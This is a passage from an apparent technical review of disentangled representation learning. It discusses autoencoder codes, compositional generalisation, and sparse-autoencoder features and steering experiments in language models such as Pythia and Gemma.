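| dSprites version, earlier type | 68.7% | 0.29 | 72.2% | 0.13 |
| dSprites version, transformer | 66.4% | 0.29 | 78.1% | 0.13 |

The less separated codes did at least as well in every row, and on Shapes3D, learning with them was about as fast. The best predictor of success was how accurately a linear classifier could read the factors from the code. For autoencoders on Shapes3D with the earlier reasoning network, this accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.91 with puzzle performance after 5,000 steps, compared with 0.62 for the best separation score.

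Nai and colleagues then compared each code with the five codes whose factors were closest to it in ease of reading, to test whether more separated codes did better. The correlation for the same separation score fell to 0.26 after 1,000 steps and 0.10 after 5,000, so separation added a little early in training and almost nothing later.

This control may be too strict. If separating the factors makes them easier to read, matching codes on readability removes part of the benefit the experiment is meant to measure. The result also concerns only separation by coordinate. A linear mixture of the factors passes the readability test perfectly and can also satisfy the symmetry definition.

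Recent reports of savings in labels also leave open whether the savings come from what a code contains or how it arranges that information, because the networks being compared may differ in both. In *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026), the codes kept 89.0% of their accuracy on Shapes3D when the number of labels fell from 10,000 to 100, compared with 86.3% for a rival method. In *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026), a linear readout of geometry explained more variance with 50 examples from one model of atoms (0.296) than with 2,000 from another (0.262).

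#### Fairness and transfer

In a fairness task, a predictor has to ignore something, such as a person's sex, which should be easier if the code stores it separately. Nai and colleagues cite Locatello and colleagues (2019), who reported better fairness with disentangled codes, and Dittadi and colleagues (2020), who reported better performance on data unlike the training data. When they examined the fairness task themselves, readability again correlated most strongly with success. They add that Träuble and colleagues reached similar conclusions in 2021 in work on transferring robots from simulation to real hardware.

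### The same information along different axes

Lachapelle and colleagues compared codes that differ only in their axes, so all of them contain the same information. If one code is a reversible linear mixture of another, a linear predictor trained without a penalty learns the same function from both (Proposition 2.2). Suppose the task is to predict an object's column. With the code (column, row), the learned weights are 1 for the column and 0 for the row. With (column + row, column − row), both weights are ½, and the predictions are the same however few examples the predictor is trained on.

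Separated and mixed codes differ in usefulness once training favours predictors that use few coordinates. If a task depends on five of 100 factors, a predictor needs five weights with a separated code and 100 with a typical mixture. Limiting the predictor to five weights would therefore exclude the right answer for the mixture. In a simulation where tasks depended on 5% of the factors, a predictor trained to use few coordinates generalised best on the separated code when examples were very scarce. The advantage disappeared as examples accumulated, and it was small unless tasks depended on a small enough share of the factors.

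This is good evidence that separation itself can help, but only with a suitable predictor and tasks. For a task that depends on column + row, the predictor needs one weight with the mixed code and two with the separated code, so the mixed code has the advantage.

### Unseen combinations of familiar factors

Researchers also hoped that a network with separate codes for shape and position could handle a familiar shape in an unfamiliar place. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this by withholding parts of dSprites from training and checking whether several kinds of variational autoencoder could reconstruct the missing pictures.

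| Pictures missing from training | Result |
|---|---|
| Small ellipses in one corner, within one range of orientations | All models largely succeeded |
| All squares in the right half | All models failed |
| All shapes in the right half | All models failed |

The degree of disentanglement did not affect which tests a model passed. Even a decoder given the true factor values, and so a perfectly separated code, could not draw squares on the right. When the more disentangled models failed, they drew the most similar shape that had appeared in that position in training, whereas the entangled ones tended to draw a blob. Montero and colleagues concluded that the models passed the easy test because the pictures left out of training resembled the training pictures.

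Models other than small autoencoders also struggled. *Lost in Latent Space* (2022) reports that Schott and colleagues tested 17 learning approaches and found moderate success on artificial images such as Shapes3D, but significantly less on more realistic images and harder tests.

#### Mixing after the code

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, investigated why a perfect code isn't enough. They gave a network separate inputs for x and y and trained it to draw a blurred spot at the position they specified. The training pictures included every value of x and every value of y, but no spots in the middle. When given a position in the middle, the network drew several spots, roughly by overlaying training pictures with the right x on others with the right y.

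They traced the fault to the layers after the input. They measured how close to perpendicular the effects of x and y were at each layer, and found that the two became more mixed deeper in the network, so a separated code was of little use to the decoder.

Forcing the network to represent each coordinate as pixels did produce correct spots in the middle. This format suits the task because multiplying a vertical stripe at x by a horizontal stripe at y gives a blurred spot. *Independent Density Estimation* (2025) similarly reports that, on fully separated inputs, a method that processes the parts separately handled unseen combinations better than a network that passed them all through shared layers.

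#### Reading compared with drawing

Gutheil and colleagues obtained much better results with classification. Their data had 5,400 possible combinations of factor values, and they trained classifiers on a new task using either the learned, separated code or the original scrambled inputs. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On combinations missing from training, classifiers using the learned code scored 0.993 with 100 training examples, while those using the scrambled inputs scored 0.973 with 4,400. When training left out every example of one pair of values, the scores were 0.987 with the learned code and 0.917 with the scrambled inputs.

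The inputs contained all the information in the code, so extra information doesn't explain the code's better results. But the encoder had already learned from 50 related tasks, and the classifier that used the inputs had not. To isolate the effect of separating the factors, the experiment would need a second code that mixed them but came from an encoder with the same earlier training.

The results conflict partly because the tasks differ. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) argues that a classifier can handle an unseen combination by reading each factor from its own part of the code, where it has already seen the value. A decoder has to combine the factors, which is harder when one changes the effect of another, as lamp brightness changes the effect of a patch's shade. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) focuses on factors that interact in this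 way and still calls the link between disentanglement and generalisation unclear.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) starts with a model that generalises to unseen combinations and works out what its codes must be like. Linearity and orthogonality here concern directions in the code, not single coordinates, so they are compatible with BYOL's success. In *Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA*, Du, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report gains of 1.5% and 2.4% over the best earlier method on questions about images that involve new combinations. Their method trains for both separation and equivariance, so these gains don't show how much separation contributed.

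### Usefulness as a definition

Some researchers already use performance instead of a separation score. *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning* (2022) tests codes on new combinations of factors. Funke and colleagues propose measuring disentanglement by accuracy after correlations change.

If codes are judged by their usefulness for later tasks, one dataset can have several good codes, and nobody has to decide which one describes the data correctly. For example, the useful coordinates for a chessboard depend on whether the piece is a rook or a bishop, and those for a circuit depend on whether the current or the voltage is fixed.

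The definition also has drawbacks. "Disentangled" would mean nothing without a list of tasks that specifies the learner and the number of examples. In the study by van Steenkiste and colleagues, differences between codes shrank as training continued, so one code could count as more disentangled than another after 10,000 steps but not after 100,000. The action-identification test by Caselles-Dupré and colleagues has the same problem.

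A thoroughly mixed code would also count as disentangled if it performed well. By this standard, the best BYOL encoders, with separation scores of about 0.13, would rank above autoencoders that scored 0.60 or more. Accepting that ranking would mean that "disentangled" no longer describes how a code is arranged, even though that arrangement was supposed to explain good performance. Usefulness is better for choosing which factors a code should separate than for testing whether it has separated them.

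### Fixing the factors with a family of tasks

Defenders of a task-based view can reply that a large enough family of tasks determines the factors, even though a single task does not. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) proved a result of this kind in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*. In their setting, a network receives noisy observations of a hidden point and classifies which side of each of several straight boundaries the point is on. Its confidence in each answer depends on the point's distance from that boundary. If there are at least as many boundaries as factors, and they face in enough different directions, these distances determine the point, much as distances to several landmarks determine a position on a map.

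Any network that gives the best possible probabilities must therefore contain an estimate of all the factors, and with common output functions, a linear readout can approximately recover that estimate. The proof depends on the noise because without it, every answer would be a certain yes or no and would give no information about distance.

This recovers the space of factors but not its axes. Random boundaries have no preferred direction, so they don't favor column and row over their sum and difference. Vafidis and colleagues count a code as disentangled if it represents the factors along perpendicular directions, even if those directions don't align with the code's coordinates.

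Sparse tasks, which each depend on only a few factors, can also determine the axes of a representation. In the main theorem of Lachapelle and colleagues, a learner sees infinitely many tasks, and its predictor for each task may use no more coordinates than the number of factors the task depends on. Under further conditions on the variety of tasks, a representation that still allows perfect predictions must recover each factor, up to order and scale, even if the factors are correlated.

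If some tasks depend only on the column and others only on the row, the sum-and-difference code needs two coordinates for each task, which exceeds the limit of one. If every task instead depends on both the column and the row, in varying proportions, the limit is two, and any reversible linear mixture of column and row meets it. These tasks then provide no reason to treat position as more than one factor.

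For categorical factors, Gutheil and colleagues proved that an optimal network of their design recovers the factors exactly, up to relabelling, if the tasks are varied enough. The proof needs at least as many tasks as there are categories in total, which is 25 for five factors with five values each. In practice 20 tasks were enough, although only three of five training runs solved them perfectly, and no run did with fewer tasks. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) also found that training one network on several tasks seemed to encourage disentanglement.

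Experiments can take the place of tasks, as in the work of Muñoz-Gil and colleagues. A laboratory that controls the current in the circuit would have reason to adopt a different pair of factors from one that controls the voltage.

Testing a representation by its usefulness still requires human judgement, because somebody has to choose the tasks or experiments. That judgement is easier to examine than one about what the factors are, because people who disagree about the factors may still agree on what a system has to do. The test is weakest for general-purpose representations, whose users will bring tasks that nobody listed in advance.

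## Separated concepts in language models

Most of the codes described so far came from encoders trained to produce them. Interpretability researchers instead study how existing trained networks work. A language model breaks text into *tokens* (words or parts of words) and predicts the next one. For every token, each layer computes an *activation*, a list of numbers that later layers use to make the prediction. In Llama2-7B, the list has 4,096 entries.

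These activations lack both modularity and completeness. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) describe single neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, called *polysemantic* neurons, and single concepts spread over many neurons. The problem is the same as before, except that activations replace images, and concepts, such as the language or tone of a text, replace factors.

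### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The simplest tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a labelled concept from the activation. If a linear probe succeeds, the concept is explicit in the strict sense, but it may still share its part of the activation with other concepts, as in the diagonal code for the grid scene. A probe can only find concepts that somebody has already labelled.

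A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It rewrites each activation x as a much longer list of features z(x), often tens of thousands, and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each feature. Training minimises an objective that Dhor and Chen state in *Intrinsic Structure* (2026):

E[‖x − Dz(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁].

The columns of D are the directions, which together form the *dictionary*. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term penalizes the sum of the sizes of the feature values, with λ setting the strength of the penalty, so most features stay at zero for any given token. A common variant, the *TopK* autoencoder, has no such penalty and keeps only the k largest values.

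Sparsity is the kind of inductive bias that the impossibility theorem requires. Suppose French text adds a unit vector to the activation, legal text adds a perpendicular unit vector, and every text is French, legal or both. The table gives the sum of the feature sizes for three dictionaries that each reconstruct the activations perfectly.

| Text | Features "French" and "legal" | The same two axes turned by 45° | Features "French", "legal" and "French legal" |
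|---|---|---|---|
| French only | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Legal only | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| French and legal | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

If a share q of the texts is both French and legal, the average is 1 + q for the separate features and 1.41 for the rotated ones. Sparsity therefore favours the separate features if q is below 0.41. Sparsity replaces statistical independence as the reason to prefer one set of axes. The concepts may be correlated, as long as one occurs without the other often enough.

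Sparsity doesn't guarantee modularity or completeness. The dictionary in the last column has no higher sparsity penalty than the others for any text, so an autoencoder with room for a third feature can lower its penalty by adding one for French legal text. Two features then represent "French", which violates completeness, and the added feature represents two concepts, which violates modularity. The objective also doesn't constrain how a feature affects the model's behaviour. As Dhor and Chen point out, it depends only on the activations of one layer and doesn't take into account the later layers that use them.

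### One feature, one meaning

Researchers usually want each feature to be *monosemantic*, or to have only one meaning. They check this by reading the texts that activate a feature most strongly, or by having a language model describe those texts and testing whether the description predicts where else the feature is active. A "French legal text" feature passes because its description is clear and accurate. Whether it is modular depends on the list of concepts, as with the cell-number code. It is not modular if language and subject are separate entries.

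This aim does not include completeness. Where a small autoencoder has one feature for a concept, a larger one may have several for more specific versions of it. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. Each of these features can be monosemantic and modular, but a user who wants to find or change the whole concept has to collect them all.

Splitting can also leave gaps in the general feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a feature for words that start with L, which may stay inactive on "lion" because a separate feature for that word activates instead. The description "starts with L" would then be right about most words but would omit the exception.

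### Different features from the same data

Paulo and Belrose also tested whether autoencoders that differ only in their random seed learn the same features. They trained the autoencoders on the same activations in the same order. They then paired the features of two autoencoders to maximize the pairs' overall similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction).

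Paulo and Belrose found that two autoencoders with 32,768 features each, trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When they compared nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M with different random seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features had accurate descriptions, so they were not simply noise. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

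*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should prioritize consistency between runs, and it reports better results. Using a version of the mean correlation coefficient that compares two dictionaries, it found a score of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders. The two results are closer than they seem, because the average similarity of the pairs can be 0.80 even if a large minority fall below a cut-off of 0.7.

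Whether a sparse autoencoder finds reproducible features also depends on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one autoencoder design on the model Gemma-2-2B, the share of features with a close match rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was only modestly worse at 5 million, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that a run has found reproducible features.

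*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features that rarely recur individually across training runs often lie in a low-dimensional subspace that does recur, so different runs learn different axes within the same subspace. The symmetry definition of disentanglement allows these differences. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that frequent features with clear meanings tend to be stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary substantially.

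#### The case for a stable core

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the view that a language model has a definite set of features. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a large dictionary, and that these occur in varied enough combinations. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity can describe the activations exactly. A smaller dictionary would need at least twice as many features to describe the activations for some texts.

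For example, a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree on its own and must add a second invented word, "nosidewalk". Once trees and sidewalks occur apart, separate words for them take less effort.

The theory predicts that a small autoencoder will find the most common atomic features and that larger ones will keep them. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn each text into a single code. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature autoencoders had matches at every larger size, up to 131,072 features. Some broad features disappeared at larger sizes, as feature splitting would suggest, but returned at still larger ones.

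This is consistent with the results on random seeds. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or 2% of the largest dictionary, so a small set of common features can stay the same across runs while a much larger set changes.

### An attempt to make the features reproducible

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) builds on findings by Paulo and Belrose and by Song and colleagues. It calls an autoencoder identifiable if separate training runs, given unlimited data, yield nearly the same dictionary and feature values, up to order and sign. Identifiability is a weaker condition than recovering the true factors, because a method could return the same wrong features every time. But if two runs return different features, they can't both have recovered the true ones.

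A stable dictionary is provably not enough, because one dictionary can describe the same activation in several ways. Suppose it contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The activation (1.4, 1.4) is 1.4 times the first direction plus 1.4 times the second, but it is also the sum of the last two. Both descriptions are exact and use two features, but they share none.

Their remedy, *iSAE*, makes up to three changes to a TopK autoencoder:

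- Features can be negative, so a single feature can represent a direction and its opposite.
- A penalty pushes features that are active together towards perpendicular directions.
- In the full version, the encoder refines its answer over five steps instead of computing it in one.

Nelson and colleagues proved that two runs will nearly agree if they reconstruct the activations well, features that occur together are close enough to perpendicular, and features occur in varied combinations. The table shows how closely the runs agreed in practice. Each figure is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

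| Autoencoder | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 (an image model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 11.3% | 39.8% | 51.9% |
| With negative values | 48.7% | 63.1% | 52.4% |
| With negative values and the penalty | 48.7% | 52.6% | 58.5% |
| With all three changes | 99.7% | 37.5% | 35.6% |

On synthetic data with a known dictionary, the full method was almost perfectly reproducible. On the real models it was less reproducible than the ordinary autoencoder, although it had the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues therefore suspect that the encoder is powerful enough but training gets stuck. On Pythia-160M, allowing negative values was the only change that clearly helped.

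The remedy also made little difference to whether the features could be changed separately. One test switches off the features for one concept and checks whether this affects classifiers for other concepts. The ordinary autoencoder scored 0.043 and the full method 0.044.

Dhor and Chen think the problem is that the objective leaves out what identifiability requires. They describe how activations change from layer to layer with a linear system and prove that its eigenvalues, which summarise these changes, can be recovered from enough data. But the eigenvalues don't correspond to concepts that people could name.

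### Four concepts in generated sentences

Reproducible features can still mix concepts, and ordinary text has no list of concepts to check them against. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, created one by writing a grammar that generates labelled sentences. It produced 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing, each with four labels:

- voice: active or passive
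- tense: present or past
- sentiment: positive, neutral or negative
- domain: news, science, fantasy or other

Researchers could correlate two values, such as positive sentiment and science, by including more sentences that had both. They then trained probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, without changing the models.

#### What the activations showed

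Probes identified the concepts much better than the autoencoders did, at least until the correlation reached 0.9. One of the best types of autoencoder learns from the differences between pairs of sentences, and its scores stayed about the same even when the two concepts were completely correlated. Autoencoders that other researchers had trained on large amounts of ordinary text did about as well as the best of those trained on the generated sentences.

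Mueller and colleagues also applied the scores that Eastwood and colleagues developed from the importance matrix. Modularity was high for every kind of autoencoder, meaning that most features carried information about only one concept. Simple classifiers could also recover the concepts almost perfectly. Completeness was low because each concept was split over many features, and a probe generally needed about ten of them before its accuracy on a concept stopped improving.

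These results suggested that changing one feature would affect only one concept, and that if steering failed, it would be because it had too little effect on that concept. But the modularity score measures how a newly trained classifier uses the features, and the later layers of the language model may use them differently.

#### What steering showed

To find out, the researchers picked the feature that correlated most strongly with each value, such as "science", and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. They measured the effect with probes on the model's final layer, as a change in each value's log-odds, a scale on which probabilities can rise or fall without reaching a limit. The *selectivity* of a feature is

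|change in the intended value| / Σ |changes in the values of other concepts|.

ReLU autoencoders, the original design, had an average selectivity of 0.29 on Pythia-70M at a correlation of 0.1. The unintended changes together were therefore about 3.4 times as large as the intended one (1/0.29), though no single unintended change was necessarily larger. If the intended value is a domain, the unintended changes are summed over seven other values (two voices, two tenses and three sentiments), so their average is about half the size of the intended change.

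| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.1 | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Trained on differences | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Steering raised the intended values, but average selectivity never reached 1, the point at which the intended change equals all the others combined. A few individual features reached it, with a maximum of 1.29. Stronger correlation in the training sentences didn't consistently lower selectivity, so correlation can't be the main reason for the side effects. Mueller and colleagues also measured how strongly a value responds to its own feature compared with the features chosen for other concepts. They call this measure *independence*, in a causal rather than a statistical sense, and its averages ranged from 0.23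 to 0.76.

The features hardly interacted, however. The sum of two features' separate effects explained 98–100% of the variance in the effect of steering both at once. For example, if one feature raises the log-odds of science by 2 and a feature chosen for positive sentiment raises them by 0.5, steering both raises them by about 2.5. The effects add up, but the sentiment feature still changes the domain. Type H₂, the condition on mixing functions that excludes interaction, has the same limitation.

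The experiment used a narrow range of sentences and only four concepts, so it shows that high modularity can coexist with poor control, but not how often this happens in practice. The steering also set a feature to five times its usual maximum, which may have produced activations that no text would and caused some of the side effects.

### Swapping one attribute of a city

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) avoided extreme values by copying a feature's value from one text to another. Their benchmark tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. For cities, the attributes are country, language, latitude, longitude, time zone and continent.

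Suppose a method identifies certain features as holding a city's continent. Researchers give the model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", but replace the values of those features with the values they have for "Tokyo is a large city". The model should now output "Asia". With the same replacement, it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The *cause* score is how often the intended attribute changes correctly, and the *isolation* score is how often the other attributes stay the same. The overall score is the average of the two.

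The table gives results for Llama2-7B as percentages, on entities and on prompts that the methods had not seen in training.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Probe-based method | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Subspace trained to change the attribute | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Subspace trained to change it and preserve the others | 60.1 | 65.6 |

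Making no change to the model would score about 50, because the intended attribute would almost never change and the others would always stay the same. The sparse autoencoder's score is therefore poor evidence that it separates the attributes, though the autoencoder was an early design. The best method learned from examples of the desired behaviour, including which attributes should not change.

Even that method could not separate country from language or latitude from longitude, and all five supervised methods had difficulty with the same pairs. The method could separate language from continent. Moving a city to another country would normally change its language too, which may be why a model links the two. Latitude and longitude don't depend on each other in this way, but both describe position, which the model may store as a single part. The test allows a part to span many coordinates,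 as the symmetry definition does, so feature splitting alone doesn't explain a low score.

### Features that detect and features that control

Steering may work poorly because researchers choose the wrong features. They usually select a feature by the texts that activate it, which shows what it detects but not what it makes the model do. Arad and colleagues measured the two separately. They used the model's output weights to find the 20 tokens that each feature's direction promotes most. The *input score* is how often the tokens that most strongly activate the feature are among these 20. The *output score* is how much the model's probability for the promoted tokens rises, with a correction for their rank, when the researchers amplify the feature.

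Two features of Gemma-2-2B show the difference. One activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it moderately had no useful effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". The other promotes the word "hair", with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

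Few of the 2,600 features from Gemma-2-2B and 4,200 from Gemma-2-9B scored high on both measures. High input scores appeared mostly in the first half of the layers, and high output scores in the last third. Features in the layers between tended to score low on both. Both scores depend on particular tokens, so they may miss features for concepts such as tense that no short list of words captures.

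Arad and colleagues improved steering on *AxBench* by selecting features with high output scores. The benchmark combines ratings of whether the concept appears, whether the text is fluent and whether it follows the instructions. For two layers of Gemma-2-9B, the steering scores were 0.55 and 0.47, compared with 0.19 and 0.14 in the benchmark's original results. Part of this gain came from differences between the experiments, since Arad and colleagues scored 0.29 and 0.39 without selection. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

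Mueller and colleagues chose features by their correlation with labels, so they may often have steered features that only detect a concept. This could explain some of the side effects, but AxBench doesn't test that explanation because it doesn't check whether other concepts stay the same. A feature that adds mentions of hair to a story and also changes its tense could still score well.

### Features as concepts and as functions

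A feature can also be important to the model without having a fixed effect. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, explain why using two terms from programming. A *value-like* feature is tied to a piece of information, such as a city's country. A *pointer-like* feature supports an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, whatever that word is.

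They looked for pointer-like features in Gemma-2-2B with four tasks that depend on the prompt: copying, matching words to labels, applying rules about invented categories, and translating. For value-like features, they used RAVEL's cities and countries. In one TopK autoencoder, removing nine pointer-like features reduced accuracy at matching words to labels from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average.

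The researchers then removed one feature at a time in many texts and recorded how the model's scores for all possible next tokens changed. If a feature always pushes the output the same way, these changes should point in one direction. Only three of the 239 pointer-like features did this, and another three had effects confined to a few dimensions. The rest had diffuse effects or fitted no pattern the method could detect.

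Value-like features had more orderly effects. Depending on the autoencoder, 14% to 36% of those with enough data had effects that formed some low-dimensional pattern. But features whose effects followed a single direction were still rare: 5 of 7,715 in the ReLU autoencoder, 14 of 1,167 in the TopK autoencoder and 6 of 1,750 in a third design.

The result for pointer-like features makes sense because copying "apple" and copying "car" have to raise the scores of different tokens. Similarly, a column shift in the grid scene is a single transformation, but the pixels it changes depend on where the object is. A feature can therefore lack a fixed direction without mixing concepts. For example, a feature for positive sentiment might raise the score of "delicious" in a restaurant review and "thrilling" in a film review while changing only sentiment. A test for mixing has to measure changes in concepts,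 as Mueller and colleagues did, rather than changes in tokens.

### The definition behind each test

All these studies use the language of separation, but they test different properties.

| Test | Property it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Explicitness | Whether the concept has its own part |
| Matching features between runs | Reproducibility | Whether the features correspond to real concepts |
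| Importance-matrix scores | Modularity and completeness, as judged by a new classifier | How the model uses the features |
| RAVEL | Modularity when a part's value changes, with parts of any size | Attributes that are not on the list |
| Selectivity | Whether changing one feature changes only one concept in the model's final layer | Whether a group of features would do better |
| Steering two features at once | Absence of interaction | Whether either feature affects several concepts |
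| Direction of effects on tokens | Whether a feature has one fixed effect | Whether varying effects involve one concept or several |

None of them requires statistical independence. The tests that change a feature come closest to the causal definitions, but they still need a list of concepts, because they can show that a feature is selective only with respect to the side effects someone chose to measure.

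Activations alone can't show whether concepts can be controlled separately. Suppose a small model has two features, a and b, that are active only on science text and always have equal values. The later layers add 0.8a − 0.8b to the log-odds of positive sentiment, so the two contributions cancel on every real sentence. The features are modular because each carries information only about domain, but completeness is low because both carry the same concept. Changing just one of them would still change the log-odds of positive sentiment.

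Steering a alone breaks the balance and changes the sentiment. Steering both features has exactly the sum of their separate effects. This reproduces the main pattern that Mueller and colleagues found, though nobody has shown that Pythia or Gemma works this way. Studying which texts activate the features could not reveal the problem, because a and b never differ in the data. Changing both by the same amount would leave the sentiment unchanged, so in this model the pair can be controlled independently of sentiment, but neither feature can be alone.
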